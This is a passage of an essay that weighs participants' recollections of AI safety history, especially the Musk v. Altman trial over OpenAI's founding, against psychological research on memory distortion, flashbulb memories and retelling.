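# Memory Error and Self-Justification in Recollections of AI Safety History

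## Why does the history of AI safety rest so heavily on recollection?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether people misuse them or a capable system pursues aims its makers never intended. A few researchers and donors worked on it in the early 2010s, and large companies and governments had joined them by the mid-2020s.

Much of what we know about this period comes from participants who described it long afterwards in interviews, in books and, in 2026, under oath in a federal court in California. They were relying on memory, and many had money or reputations at stake in how the story was told. Emails, announcements, grant pages and a private journal also survive from the time, so historians can check some of the accounts against what people wrote before they knew how things would end.

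### The people and the dates

Most of these episodes involve the same few people. Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was an early funder of AI safety research and helped found OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that began as a nonprofit and later released the chatbot ChatGPT. His co-founders included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Altman headed the start-up investor Y Combinator at the time and is now OpenAI's chief executive. Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe and is now OpenAI's president. Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher, left Google and became OpenAI's chief scientist.

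Larry Page co-founded Google, which bought DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis co-founded. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, was an early funder of OpenAI. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

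The main dates are these:

- **2012:** Musk and Hassabis meet, by later accounts.
- **January 2014:** Google agrees to buy DeepMind.
- **2014:** Tegmark and several colleagues found FLI.
- **January 2015:** FLI holds a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, and later that month announces a gift of $10 million from Musk for safety research.
- **December 2015:** The founders announce OpenAI.
- **March 2017:** Open Philanthropy announces a grant of $30 million to OpenAI.
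- **August and September 2017:** Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever negotiate over what legal form OpenAI should take.
- **February 2018:** Musk leaves OpenAI's board.

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the next year, and Microsoft made its first investment in it.

### Why memory carries so much of the weight

The field's ideas are well documented. Its early researchers published papers and books and argued at length on public forums, so nobody needs to ask them now what they thought in 2014 about, say, machines that resist being switched off. The gaps are in the record of who said what to whom, what one person promised another, and why people acted as they did.

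Part of the reason is that some of this history took place in small private meetings. The 2017 negotiation over OpenAI's structure took about six weeks and involved four people, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026). Musk's explanation of why he started OpenAI depends on a conversation with Page. Friends don't take minutes of their conversations, so unless one of them writes down what was said soon afterward, anyone who later wants to know has to ask them.

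Confidentiality limited what other witnesses could say publicly. FLI held the Puerto Rico conference under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but forbids them to attribute it to a speaker. Even an attendee with excellent notes could not publish who had argued for what, so most of the named accounts that reached print were people's accounts of themselves. For some years, until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company.

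Decisions were also made informally. Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why in early 2025, his lawyer Marc Toberoff answered that the relationship between Musk and Altman had been "built on trust", as Fortune (2025) reported. With no contract to show what conditions the money carried, whether OpenAI had promised to stay a nonprofit had to be judged from scattered emails and what the parties remembered.

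Finally, the founders kept telling the story. Tegmark described the Puerto Rico conference in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Musk gave his version of OpenAI's origins in podcast interviews and to his biographer Walter Isaacson, whose book came out in 2023. By the time the story reached court, it had two competing versions, which Metz and Isaac (2026) describe in *OpenAI trial starts with two very different tales*. In Musk's version, Altman's greed turned a charity into a business. In OpenAI's, Musk wanted the business for himself and left when the others refused.

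### Recollection, contemporaneous document, oral history

A *recollection* is a participant's account of an event, given later from memory. Musk gave one on 28 April 2026 when, as Metz and Isaac report, he told the jury that he had come up with OpenAI's name, recruited its key people and raised its funding, all more than ten years earlier. The term covers accurate accounts as well as inaccurate ones.

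A *contemporaneous document* is a record that someone made during an event or soon after it, before knowing its outcome. One example is the journal that Brockman kept in OpenAI's early years. When he wrote in it in 2017, he did not know that ChatGPT would succeed or that Musk would sue him. Such records are valuable to historians because their writers did not know the outcome, but they can still mislead, since people may write an email to persuade someone or a journal entry in a bad mood.

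*Oral history* is the recording and study of interviews with people about events they lived through. The Computer History Museum in California, for example, records long interviews with computing pioneers and publishes the transcripts. An oral historian studies the relevant documents beforehand, lets the speaker talk at length and keeps the recording where others can consult it. These interviews still rely on memory, but the conditions are quite different from those of a podcast, where the host may not check any claims, or a trial, where a lawyer chooses questions to win.

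### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's lawsuits against his former partners have put more recollections and documents on the public record than any historian has. He first sued in a San Francisco state court on 29 February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August.

Musk's complaint grew to 26 claims by November 2024. On the eve of trial he dropped his fraud allegations, which left two claims, according to Fortune (2026). The first was breach of charitable trust. Musk said that his donations bound OpenAI to a charitable purpose, and that Altman and Brockman broke that obligation by building a commercial company. The second was unjust enrichment, the allegation that they had wrongly profited from doing so. Some sources list three claims because they include one accusing Microsoft of aiding the breach. Musk wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's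 nonprofit foundation, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the for-profit dismantled, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI's lawyers replied that the money had come without conditions, that Musk himself had supported a for-profit arm, and that he was now trying to damage a competitor of xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023. In its motion for summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that no charitable trust existed and that Musk would have no standing to enforce one anyway. The defendants also argued that he had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers let the trust claim go forward in January 2026, though she described the evidence as unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

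#### How the founders' emails became public

OpenAI published a first selection of old emails on its website in March 2024, within a week of Musk's first suit. Musk filed many more in the federal case that November, and OpenAI responded with a second selection in December. By March 2025, when the court ruled on his request for an injunction, Musk was using his emails with Altman and Brockman to argue that his funding had depended on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit (Fortune, 2025).

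The trial exhibits added hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and internal meeting notes to the record, according to Tom's Hardware. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, obtained Brockman's journal and questioned him about it in front of the jury. Text messages between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also became public, according to SFist (2026), though these date from long after the founding.

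Historians rarely get material like these court exhibits about living people so soon after the events. The exhibits are better evidence than the emails a company chooses to post on its own site, because litigants have to hand over relevant papers, even unflattering ones. But the lawyers on each side still chose what to show, and a subpoena can't recover a phone call that nobody noted down.

#### The trial

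The court seated nine jurors on 27 April 2026, after five hours of questioning that began with a pool of 40 people. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026) reported that the jury was advisory, so the judge would make the final decision on liability.

The jurors heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days of testimony. Musk testified from 28 to 30 April. Other witnesses included Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Musk's financial manager Jared Birchall, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member close to Musk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California offered the public a live audio stream from 4 May but prohibited anyone from recording it, according to its notice *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026). Musk testified before the stream began, so people outside the courtroom know his testimony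 from transcripts and reporters.

Two weeks into the Musk v. Altman trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers remarked that the case, like many others, depended on whom the jurors believed. The reporter who quoted her in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) had not yet seen a document or contract that settled the matter.

#### The verdict and its legal ground

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found unanimously for OpenAI on the basis of the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. The judge accepted the verdict at once. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), citing CNBC, quotes the court as saying that the two main claims were "dismissed as untimely". The technology site devtake gives the cutoff dates as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. These are consistent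 with the case because they fall two or three years before Musk's federal complaint of August 2024 and the expanded version he filed that November. The claim against Microsoft also failed. Piedmont Exedra reports that it failed because it depended on the trust claim, while other reports say it too missed the deadline.

The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the timing questions (The Decoder, 2026). They made no finding on whether the founders had promised Musk a permanent nonprofit or whether anyone had broken such a promise, so the verdict did not decide whose memory of OpenAI's founding was right.

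The jurors did decide one question about Musk's own past, which was whether he had sued too late. The judge had twice refused to dismiss the case on that ground because the two sides disagreed about the facts. Musk maintained that the breach was incomplete, or at least that he was unaware of it, until a Microsoft investment in 2023 removed the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit had existed since 2019. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes how she left that dispute to the jury, which rejected Musk's timeline. The jury did not thereby find that he misremembered. Under California law, the time limit for suing can start once a person has reason to suspect a wrong, so a juror could believe everything Musk said about his state of mind and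 still conclude that he should have suspected a breach earlier.

The lawyers interpreted the result in their own favour. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called the decision substantive and told reporters the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". Molo called it technical and stressed that there was no finding on the charitable trust. Molo's description is closer to what the jury answered, but the verdict supports neither his belief that Musk would otherwise have won nor Savitt's remark about "stories".

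#### The appeal

Musk announced on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported. Molo planned to ask permission to appeal immediately, without waiting for the claims and counterclaims that the judge had left out of the fast-tracked trial. The judge had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the deadline depended on a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. The advisory jury's verdict technically has no standing before a higher court, the law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), so Musk would have to challenge the judge's own decision.

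The reports from May establish that an appeal was promised, but not that one was filed. Six months later, *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻 relaying Reuters, still described Musk as having lost in California and did not mention an appeal. The report was about a separate suit, in which two of Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. That suit is due before a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2027.

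## How accurate is memory for a meeting or conversation years later?

The jury in *Musk v. Altman* did not have to decide whose memory of OpenAI's founding was right, and with no recording, it would have struggled to. Psychologists get around this problem by studying recorded events, or staging events themselves, and comparing what participants say later with what happened. They find that people forget most of a meeting, but that much of what they volunteer about it afterwards is true. People are poor at remembering exact words, dates and who said what, and arguments about the founding of an organisation often depend on those details.

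### How people rebuild an event from memory

Psychologists call memory *reconstructive* because people remember an event by rebuilding it from fragments, general knowledge and present beliefs. Much of the idea comes from Frederic Bartlett, a British psychologist who had adults read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and retell it after various delays. According to *Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales* (Harsch, 2010), Bartlett reported in 1932 that his readers dropped details, simplified the plot, replaced unfamiliar elements with ones from their own culture and added explanations so that the story made sense to them. He also noticed that people often recalled their attitude to the story first, then produced details to justify it.

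Memory for a conversation is incomplete from the start. Each person plans a reply while the other is still talking, as Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, so nobody gives full attention to what they hear. Listeners then remember a sparse version of the point and forget most of the wording. They remember jokes, indiscretions and remarks that seemed out of place better than routine talk, according to a review by Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018), *How We Remember Conversation*. Over the following weeks, people forget the details faster than the general points. They also tend to forget where they learned something before they forget the thing itself.

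When someone asks about the conversation years later, a cue such as a name or a room brings back some of the fragments. The person fills the gaps with knowledge of how such occasions usually go and with things learned or concluded since, without feeling that they are guessing. In *What Are Flashbulb Memories?*, Craik and Jacoby repeat an example from the psychologist Ulric Neisser's own life. For years he clearly remembered sitting in the living room as a boy, listening to a baseball game on the radio, when an announcer interrupted with news of the attack on Pearl Harbor. He eventually realized that the attack happened in December, when nobody broadcasts baseball games.

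### John Dean and the White House tapes

John Dean was President Nixon's counsel and a central figure in the cover-up that followed the 1972 break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. In June 1973 he testified to a Senate committee, opening with a 245-page statement that described dozens of meetings. He had no notes or diary, so he had gone through a file of newspaper clippings and asked himself what he had been doing when each story appeared. His account was so detailed that some writers called him a human tape recorder. The committee later learned that Nixon had been secretly taping conversations in the Oval Office.

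Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, compared the testimony with the transcripts of two meetings, the only two for which he had both Dean's account and an apparently unedited text. One took place on 15 September 1972, nine months before Dean testified. A grand jury had that day indicted the five burglars and two minor figures, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, and nobody more senior. Dean went in expecting praise. Robert Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, was there too. This is how Dean described the opening of the meeting, next to what the transcript contains:

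| Dean's testimony | The transcript |
|---|---|
| Nixon asked him to sit down. | Nixon did not say this, though he may have gestured. |
| Nixon said Haldeman had kept him posted on Dean's work. | Nixon did not say this. |
| Nixon told him he had done a good job at a difficult task. | Nixon remarked that Dean had had "quite a day". He praised Dean only later, in a striking phrase that Dean did not recall. |
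| Nixon was pleased that the case had stopped with Liddy. | Nixon did not mention Liddy. Haldeman and Dean talked about the indictments with satisfaction. |
| Dean said he could not take the credit. | Dean did not say this. |
| Dean warned that the matter might one day unravel. | Dean predicted that nothing would "come crashing down" by election day. |

Neisser concluded that hardly a word of Dean's account was true and that it failed even as a paraphrase. But the senators mainly wanted to know whether Nixon knew about the cover-up, and Dean was right that he did. In the real conversation, Dean and Haldeman discussed it in front of Nixon, who asked occasional questions and never seemed surprised. Neisser thought Dean had described the meeting as he wished it had gone, with Dean receiving praise at the start and wisely seeing trouble coming.

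Neisser did not think Dean was lying. The real conversation was just as damaging to Nixon as the one Dean described, so Dean had little to gain by inventing one. And when Senator Howard Baker asked whether Nixon had actually said that the indictments had spared the White House, Dean said he couldn't recall. But Baker kept pressing for exact language, and Dean eventually agreed that his version of Nixon's thanks was close to the president's own words. He also insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that does not appear in the transcript.

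Dean remembered the other meeting, on 21 March 1973, much better. It took place three months before he testified. He had asked to see Nixon alone to explain how bad things had become, and his account of that first hour matches the transcript closely in substance. But he had prepared this speech in advance, delivered it mostly as planned and probably gone over it many times since. When he told the senators about his warning of a cancer on the presidency, he made it stronger, adding that the cancer would kill the president himself if nobody removed it.

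Dean barely mentioned the rest of that meeting, after Haldeman joined him and Nixon. In that part, Nixon returned several times to the idea of finding a million dollars for the men blackmailing the White House. Dean remembered this but placed it on 13 March, eight days early. He told the senators he could vividly remember Nixon rolling back his chair, leaning towards Haldeman and saying that a million dollars was no problem. The transcript of the 13 March meeting contains no such remark.

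Neisser coined the word *repisodic* for memories that feel like a single episode but stand for something that happened repeatedly. Dean, for example, remembered the million dollars because Nixon kept bringing it up. A witness can therefore be wrong about most of the conversations he describes but right about what was going on. Such testimony is much more useful for learning what the founders of an organisation generally thought than for establishing whether one person made a promise on a particular evening.

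One witness's memory of two meetings is weak evidence for a general rule. Neisser guessed that Dean reconstructed more than most people would, because Dean was ambitious and so much depended on his testimony. The people who testified about OpenAI's founding also had a great deal at stake, so Dean's case may be closer to theirs than to an ordinary person's.

### Memories of shocking news

In 1977 the psychologists Roger Brown and James Kulik proposed that when people hear shocking news, the brain records something like a photograph of the moment, including where they were and who told them. Brown and Kulik called this a *flashbulb memory*. Their evidence came largely from people who could still describe hearing about John F. Kennedy's assassination more than a decade later, but the psychologists had no earlier accounts to check these descriptions against.

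On 29 January 1986, the day after the space shuttle Challenger exploded, Neisser and Nicole Harsch had 106 students at Emory University in Atlanta write down how they had heard the news. About 32 months later, 44 of them who were still at the university answered the same questions. The researchers scored each later account against the original on a scale from 0 to 7. They gave up to two points each for where the student was, what the student was doing, and who or what had told them, and one point for the time of day and who was with them combined.

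Harsch reports an average score of 2.95. Three students got full marks and 15 scored 0 or 1. Yet the students rated their confidence at 4.17 out of 5 on average, and the more confident students were not significantly more accurate.

The original chapter, *Phantom flashbulbs* (1992), opens with RT, a student who in 1988 remembered first hearing about the Challenger explosion from a news flash while watching television with her roommate. She gave each part of the memory the top confidence rating. But the day after the explosion, she had written that some people walked into her religion class talking about it, and that she went to her room after class to watch the coverage. She may well have been remembering a real broadcast that she watched after she had already heard the news.

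Many of her fellow students seem to have made the same mistake. The share who said they had learned of the explosion from television rose from 21% the day after to 45% in 1988. Six months later, the researchers interviewed 40 of the students and showed them what they had written in 1986. Nobody whose account had changed recovered the original memory. Most seemed to prefer the new version, and one suggested that he must have filled in the first form in a hurry.

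The Challenger study didn't test ordinary memories, so it couldn't show whether people remember news of a disaster better or worse than other events. Talarico and Rubin (2003) made that comparison in *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*. On 12 September 2001 they asked 54 students at Duke University how they had heard about the previous day's terrorist attacks. They also asked about an everyday event, such as a party, from the few days before. They asked a third of the students again after one week, another third after six weeks and the rest after 32 weeks.

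The students' memories of September 11 and of the everyday event got worse at about the same rate, with fewer details that matched the first account and more that contradicted it. The students became less confident in their memory of the everyday event but stayed just as confident about September 11. Those who had the strongest physical reactions at the time, such as a pounding heart or a knotted stomach, were later more certain of their memories, though no more consistent. Talarico and Rubin found the same pattern over a full year in *Flashbulb memories are special after all* (2007). In *Flashbulb Memory* (2024), Talarico still describes omissions and false additions as equally common in flashbulb and ordinary personal memories.

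All these students were remembering how they heard about an event that happened to other people. Someone who helped found a laboratory took part in the event and had better reason to pay attention. The results on confidence probably apply to founders more easily than the results on accuracy, since they concern how people judge their own memories.

### What confidence measures

In the Challenger study, the students who were surest of their memories were those whose 1988 and 1989 accounts agreed with each other, whether or not either account was right. Their confidence seems to have depended on how settled the story had become. A participant who has told the same story about a meeting for ten years may therefore sound extremely sure of it even if it is inaccurate.

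Vividness, such as Dean's ability to picture Nixon's chair, is no safer a guide to accuracy. *Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition*, a 2026 paper on two experiments, advises against treating high confidence as a reliable sign of accuracy even when the memory is vivid.

Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin note that people are more likely to hesitate, or to hedge with an "I guess", when they recall something false. A historian should therefore keep the hedges when quoting an interview. But repeated questioning can disrupt the relation between confidence and accuracy, so how sure someone sounds is a better guide to accuracy in a first, unrehearsed answer than in testimony given after months of preparation.

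### The case for trusting memory

*The Truth Is Out There* (Diamond, Armson and Levine, 2020) gives good reason to think that recollections are worth more than the evidence so far might suggest. To find out how often people make mistakes about real experiences when nobody is trying to mislead them, the researchers tested memory for two events whose details they could verify. One was an audio-guided art tour that they had designed, and the other was a scripted mask-fitting procedure that a hospital required of all its employees.

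According to Discover's *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory*, the researchers asked 74 people to describe one of these events in as much detail as they could, between two days and two years after it happened. They then split each description into single details, such as an action, an object or a position in the room, and checked all those they could verify. Between 93% and 95% of the checked details were correct, and accuracy was no lower for older participants or older memories.

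Before publishing, the team described the experiment to memory scientists and other academics, who predicted that people would get more than half of the details wrong. Diamond (2021), in *How accurate is our memory?*, suggests that decades of experiments on how to distort memory had led his colleagues to distrust it too much. Still, 76% of the participants made at least one error.

Even the best recall covered only about a quarter of the experience, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Someone who recalls twenty details of such an event probably gets about nineteen right and leaves out at least sixty more.

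When people forget that much, a denial is weak evidence. *Memory as History*, an essay in American Heritage, describes conflicting accounts of how Wendell Willkie, the Republican candidate for president in 1940, chose his running mate. Samuel Pryor, a party official whom Willkie had telephoned for advice, said nobody had ever mentioned Senator Robert Taft for the job. But John Hollister, one of Taft's aides, remembered taking the offer to Taft and bringing back an immediate no. Pryor may have forgotten the offer or never known about it, so his denial is weaker evidence than Hollister's memory of delivering it.

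### Why the studies disagree

The gap between 2.95 out of 7 and 95% correct has several causes, and each affects how to read an interview or transcript.

Measured accuracy depends partly on how the researcher asks. Diamond's participants chose what to report, and people who choose tend to leave out whatever they are unsure of. A direct question such as "Who was with you?" can lead people to answer even when they don't remember. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin distinguish two senses of accuracy: how much of the event a person reports and how much of the report is true. Prompting usually increases how much people report but lowers the proportion that is true. In a review, Koriat and colleagues (2000) observe that traditional memory research concentrated on quantity, and that interest in accuracy was a marked departure.

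In extreme cases, questioning can create a false memory. In the "lost in the mall" experiments, researchers tried to convince adults that they had got lost in a shopping centre as children. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (2025), a review of this work, describes a recent replication that also asked participants whether they themselves believed the memory. It adds that other research has found false memories largely indistinguishable from real ones. Diamond says his results apply when there are no leading questions and no misinformation. Those conditions are not met when a podcast host asks a leading question such as "and that's when you decided to start OpenAI?"

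Prompting alone can't explain the Challenger results, because RT and her classmates also wrote free descriptions, and many of those were wrong too. A more likely reason is that the students had many similar moments to confuse. They heard the news, heard it again from friends and watched the footage repeatedly, whereas the art tour happened once. The scoring also matters, because a student who remembered the wrong moment could lose the points for place, activity and informant at once, whereas Diamond's team counted small details one by one.

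The studies also tested different things. Diamond's team checked recollections of actions, objects and places, which are easier to recall than speech. Across the experiments that Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin review, people recalled 0 to 20% of the ideas in a conversation after delays of several minutes to several weeks. In one experiment, 128 people had an unstructured seven-minute conversation and tried to recall it five minutes later. They recalled 10% of its ideas on average, counting paraphrases as correct, and individual scores ranged from 0 to 40%.

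Experiments on conversation differ on how often people make errors, not counting omissions. One cited in the review found an error rate of only 7%, close to Diamond's figure. In another, only 56% of the statements that people attributed to their partner were accurate. Even for ordinary events, the figures depend heavily on the design of the experiment, as *Minimal memory for details in real life events* (2018) points out. The studies of free recall agree that people leave out a great deal. The rate of false additions varies much more, and seems to rise when people are asked leading questions, have experienced similar occasions, or have to say whose idea something was.

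### Remembering the fact and forgetting the source

*Source confusion* means remembering a detail correctly but mistaking where it came from. It helps explain the other 44% in that last experiment, the statements that participants wrongly attributed to their partner. Most often, these were things participants had read before the conversation or inferred during it. People who read the same papers and emails before they meet, as AI researchers do, have many chances to make this mistake.

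People who forget who said something often infer the speaker from who seems likely to have said it. In experiments, people tend to attribute a statement about the law to a lawyer rather than a doctor. They also mix up speakers from the same social group. People could therefore misremember an early remark about the dangers of AI as coming from someone who later became known for such remarks. People can also sincerely claim as their own a remark they heard from somebody else.

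Dean testified that Nixon had brought up J. Edgar Hoover, the former head of the FBI, in the September meeting, but Dean had done so himself. After Nixon complained that opponents had bugged his 1968 campaign, Dean said he understood that only Hoover had known about it, and Haldeman immediately contradicted him. Neisser wondered whether Dean had forgotten his part because Haldeman had put him down so sharply.

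After enough time, people can confuse what they did with what they read about. In 1825 the organisers of a monument to the 1775 battle of Bunker Hill, near Boston, collected statements from 40 veterans who had fought there or claimed to have. The historian George Ellis examined the statements in 1842 and concluded, in a passage quoted by American Heritage, that many of the men had told the story so often that they no longer separated what they had seen from what they had read, heard or dreamed. Some could not have been anywhere near the battle. Fifty years is a much longer delay than anyone faces with the history of AI safety, but the problem Ellis described also depends on how often people have told their stories.

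### Dates and the order of events

People don't seem to organize their memories by date. Willem Wagenaar, a Dutch psychologist, showed this in a 1986 study of his own memory. Over six years he wrote down about 2,400 events from his life, noting what happened, who was involved, where it took place and when. Later he used these facts one at a time as cues to try to recall the rest. What had happened was the best cue, and the date alone was almost useless.

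People usually have to work out when an event happened. They may remember that it was cold, that they were still in their old job, or that it came just before something whose date they know. This often gets them close, but it goes wrong when they attach the event to the wrong landmark. Dean used newspaper stories as landmarks, with more care than most interviewees take, and still misdated Nixon's talk of a million dollars by eight days. Neisser suspected that Dean thought of 21 March as the day of his own great speech and so did not place anything else on it. This kind of error does not affect the memory of the event itself, so a wrong date is a poor reason to dismiss the rest of an account.

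A dating error of a few months can still seriously weaken an argument about causes. If a quarrel led someone to start a company, the quarrel has to come first, and such an error may reverse the order. People can also misremember the order itself. In a companion study to the one on the art tour, older adults were less likely than younger ones to remember the correct order of events, although both groups were equally accurate on details, according to Baycrest, a health centre for older people in Toronto. RT also got the order wrong when she recalled the Challenger news, if the broadcast she remembered was the one she watched after class.

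People have some sense of this weakness. In *Flashbulb memories for the declaration of the COVID-19 alarm state*, a 2025 study, people of various ages rated how sure they were of each part of their memory of hearing that announcement. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave 6.41 to where they had been and only 4.29 to the time of day. These ratings measure confidence rather than accuracy, but a witness who is unsure when something happened may have good reason to be.

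### What a witness is likely to get right

No single experiment has tested all these kinds of detail against the same record. Taken together, the studies suggest roughly this order, from the most reliable to the least:

1. **The general situation.** Witnesses are usually right about what the people around them wanted, feared and were working on, because they saw it many times. Dean was right about the cover-up even when almost every sentence he attributed to Nixon was wrong.
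2. **Presence.** People generally know whether they attended a meeting, especially one that mattered to them. They are less reliable about who else was in the room, and a famous event may attract people who were not there.
3. **The gist of a particular conversation.** This is good for a point that the witness prepared, repeated or cared about, and it can be close to worthless for the rest. People tend to recall more of their own side, with 16.7% of their own ideas against 12.7% of their partner's after a week in one experiment that Brown-Schmidt and colleagues cite, though some studies find no such difference.
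4. **Order.** A witness may keep the broad sequence, particularly where one event could not have happened without another. Two separate conversations from the same season can easily change places.
5. **Date.** The year is often right if the witness can tie the event to a job, a move or a public event. An exact day from memory alone deserves little trust.
6. **Who said what.** A witness may preserve an idea accurately and give it to the wrong person. The risk is greatest when everyone present held similar views or had read the same things.
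7. **Exact words.** Quotation marks around a remembered sentence usually enclose a paraphrase. A striking or much-repeated phrase may survive, as Dean's cancer did, but even he changed what came after it.

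## What does repeated telling do to a story?

John Dean probably remembered his phrase about a cancer because he had gone over it so often. OpenAI's founders have had many more years to go over their stories, with podcast hosts, a biographer, lawyers and finally a jury.

Repeated telling can change a story. A person's version becomes more fixed as they rehearse it. People also adjust a story to suit their listeners, and may later remember the adjusted version. When witnesses talk to each other, they adopt details they never saw and forget some of what they did see. A historian therefore needs to know how often someone has told a story, who was listening, and which other witnesses they had already talked to.

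### How one person's version settles

Bartlett, whose readers retold "The War of the Ghosts", studied retelling in two ways. In *repeated reproduction*, the same person recalls the story several times. In *serial reproduction*, one person recalls it, a second person reads that version and recalls it, and so on. The two methods give quite different results, though people who cite him tend to conflate them. *Bartlett revisited* compared them directly using lists of words. Recall of the original words stayed constant when one person made repeated attempts, but declined markedly when the words were passed from person to person. Word lists are much simpler than stories, but the result suggests that an account one witness has told ten times is more reliable than an account that has passed through ten people.

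Bartlett reported in 1932 that errors built up when the same person recalled a story repeatedly over a long period. Several psychologists tried to repeat this finding, failed, and concluded that it might not be repeatable. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure more closely. They tested people 15 minutes after reading the story, again after a week, and, if they could still find them, again after six months. Like Bartlett, they found that errors built up. People recalled less as time passed, and more of what they did recall was distorted.

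The gaps between tests seem to explain much of the disagreement. In 1913 Philip Ballard found that people could remember more of a poem on a second attempt than on the first. Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, tried to reconcile his results with Bartlett's and concluded that the interval between tests mattered most. People tend to improve when attempts are close together and to forget when they are far apart. Someone who described a meeting to colleagues that evening and again the next day has probably kept more of it than someone who first told the story five years later.

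Bartlett also considered memory more reliable than his reputation suggests. According to *Misremembering Bartlett (2002)*, he gave several examples of impressively detailed and accurate recall, and neither his experiments nor his theory supports the conclusion that memory is inherently unreliable.

The best evidence on how a real memory settles over many years comes from *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015). The researchers began surveying people in several American cities on 17 September 2001, six days after the attacks. They repeated the survey in August of 2002, 2004 and 2011, and 202 people answered all four times. Each survey asked the same six questions about how people had heard of the attacks, including where they were, what they were doing and who or what had told them.

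After 11 months, on average only 63% of people's answers matched those they gave in the first survey. The figure fell another seven percentage points over the next two years, then did not change significantly between 2004 and 2011. Average confidence stayed above 4 out of 5 throughout. In 2011, people who were more confident in their memories were no more consistent than the others.

Once people had changed an answer, they tended to keep the new one. One participant first reported making breakfast in the kitchen, but a year later remembered folding laundry in a dorm room, and in both 2004 and 2011 remembered ironing there. Another first reported learning of the attacks from the *Today* show, but in all three later surveys said that a girl in the dorm had come in with the news. RT in the Challenger study made the opposite change, first reporting that she heard the news from classmates and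 later remembering that she saw it on television. People whose 2002 answer differed from their original were more likely to repeat the new answer in 2004 than to return to the original. Those who repeated it in 2004 were much more likely to do so again in 2011.

Memories of the attacks themselves changed differently, because people kept encountering the facts. In the first survey, 90% knew where President Bush had been that morning, but a year later 60% did. The figure rose to 85% in the third survey, three months after the release of Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, which shows Bush at length in a classroom. It was still 83% seven years later. Even people who hadn't seen the film improved, presumably because the scene was widely shown in the news.

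No film could have corrected the participant who remembered ironing. Memories of private conversations between a company's founders usually can't be corrected either, until somebody finds an email or a court orders one produced.

Hirst and colleagues also asked people how much they had talked about the attacks. The amount had no detectable relation to how consistent their memories were, but in the first three years, people who had talked more were slightly more confident. The researchers could only compare later answers with the first survey, which may itself have contained mistakes, and only a tenth of the people who answered that survey stayed to the end. They also didn't count how often each person had told the story of their own morning. The study is therefore good evidence that a version of events settles early and lasts, but weaker evidence that retelling causes this.

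In 1955 the psychologist Kay had people recall a written passage, then presented the same passage every week and asked them to recall it again. Most of their errors and omissions persisted. Fritz, Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment in *When further learning fails* (2000) and found very little further learning after the first attempt at recall. A witness who reads an old email before an interview may therefore still tell the story the way they first told it.

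### Telling a story for an audience

People rarely aim at strict accuracy when they tell a story. Marsh and Tversky (2004), in *Spinning the stories of our lives*, asked people to keep a record of when and how they told others about events in their own lives. The participants said they had distorted 61% of these retellings by exaggerating, playing down, adding or leaving out something. They regarded only 42% as inaccurate, so they evidently thought that some distortion was acceptable. When they told the same story more than once, they changed it 76% of the time, and put this down to having different listeners, according to a review of this research, In-Mind's *Was that how it happened?*

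A person who distorts a story at a dinner party may still remember the original well. In *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories*, Tversky and Marsh (2000) tested whether the distortion affects memory. They gave students stories to read, so the researchers knew exactly what each student was trying to remember.

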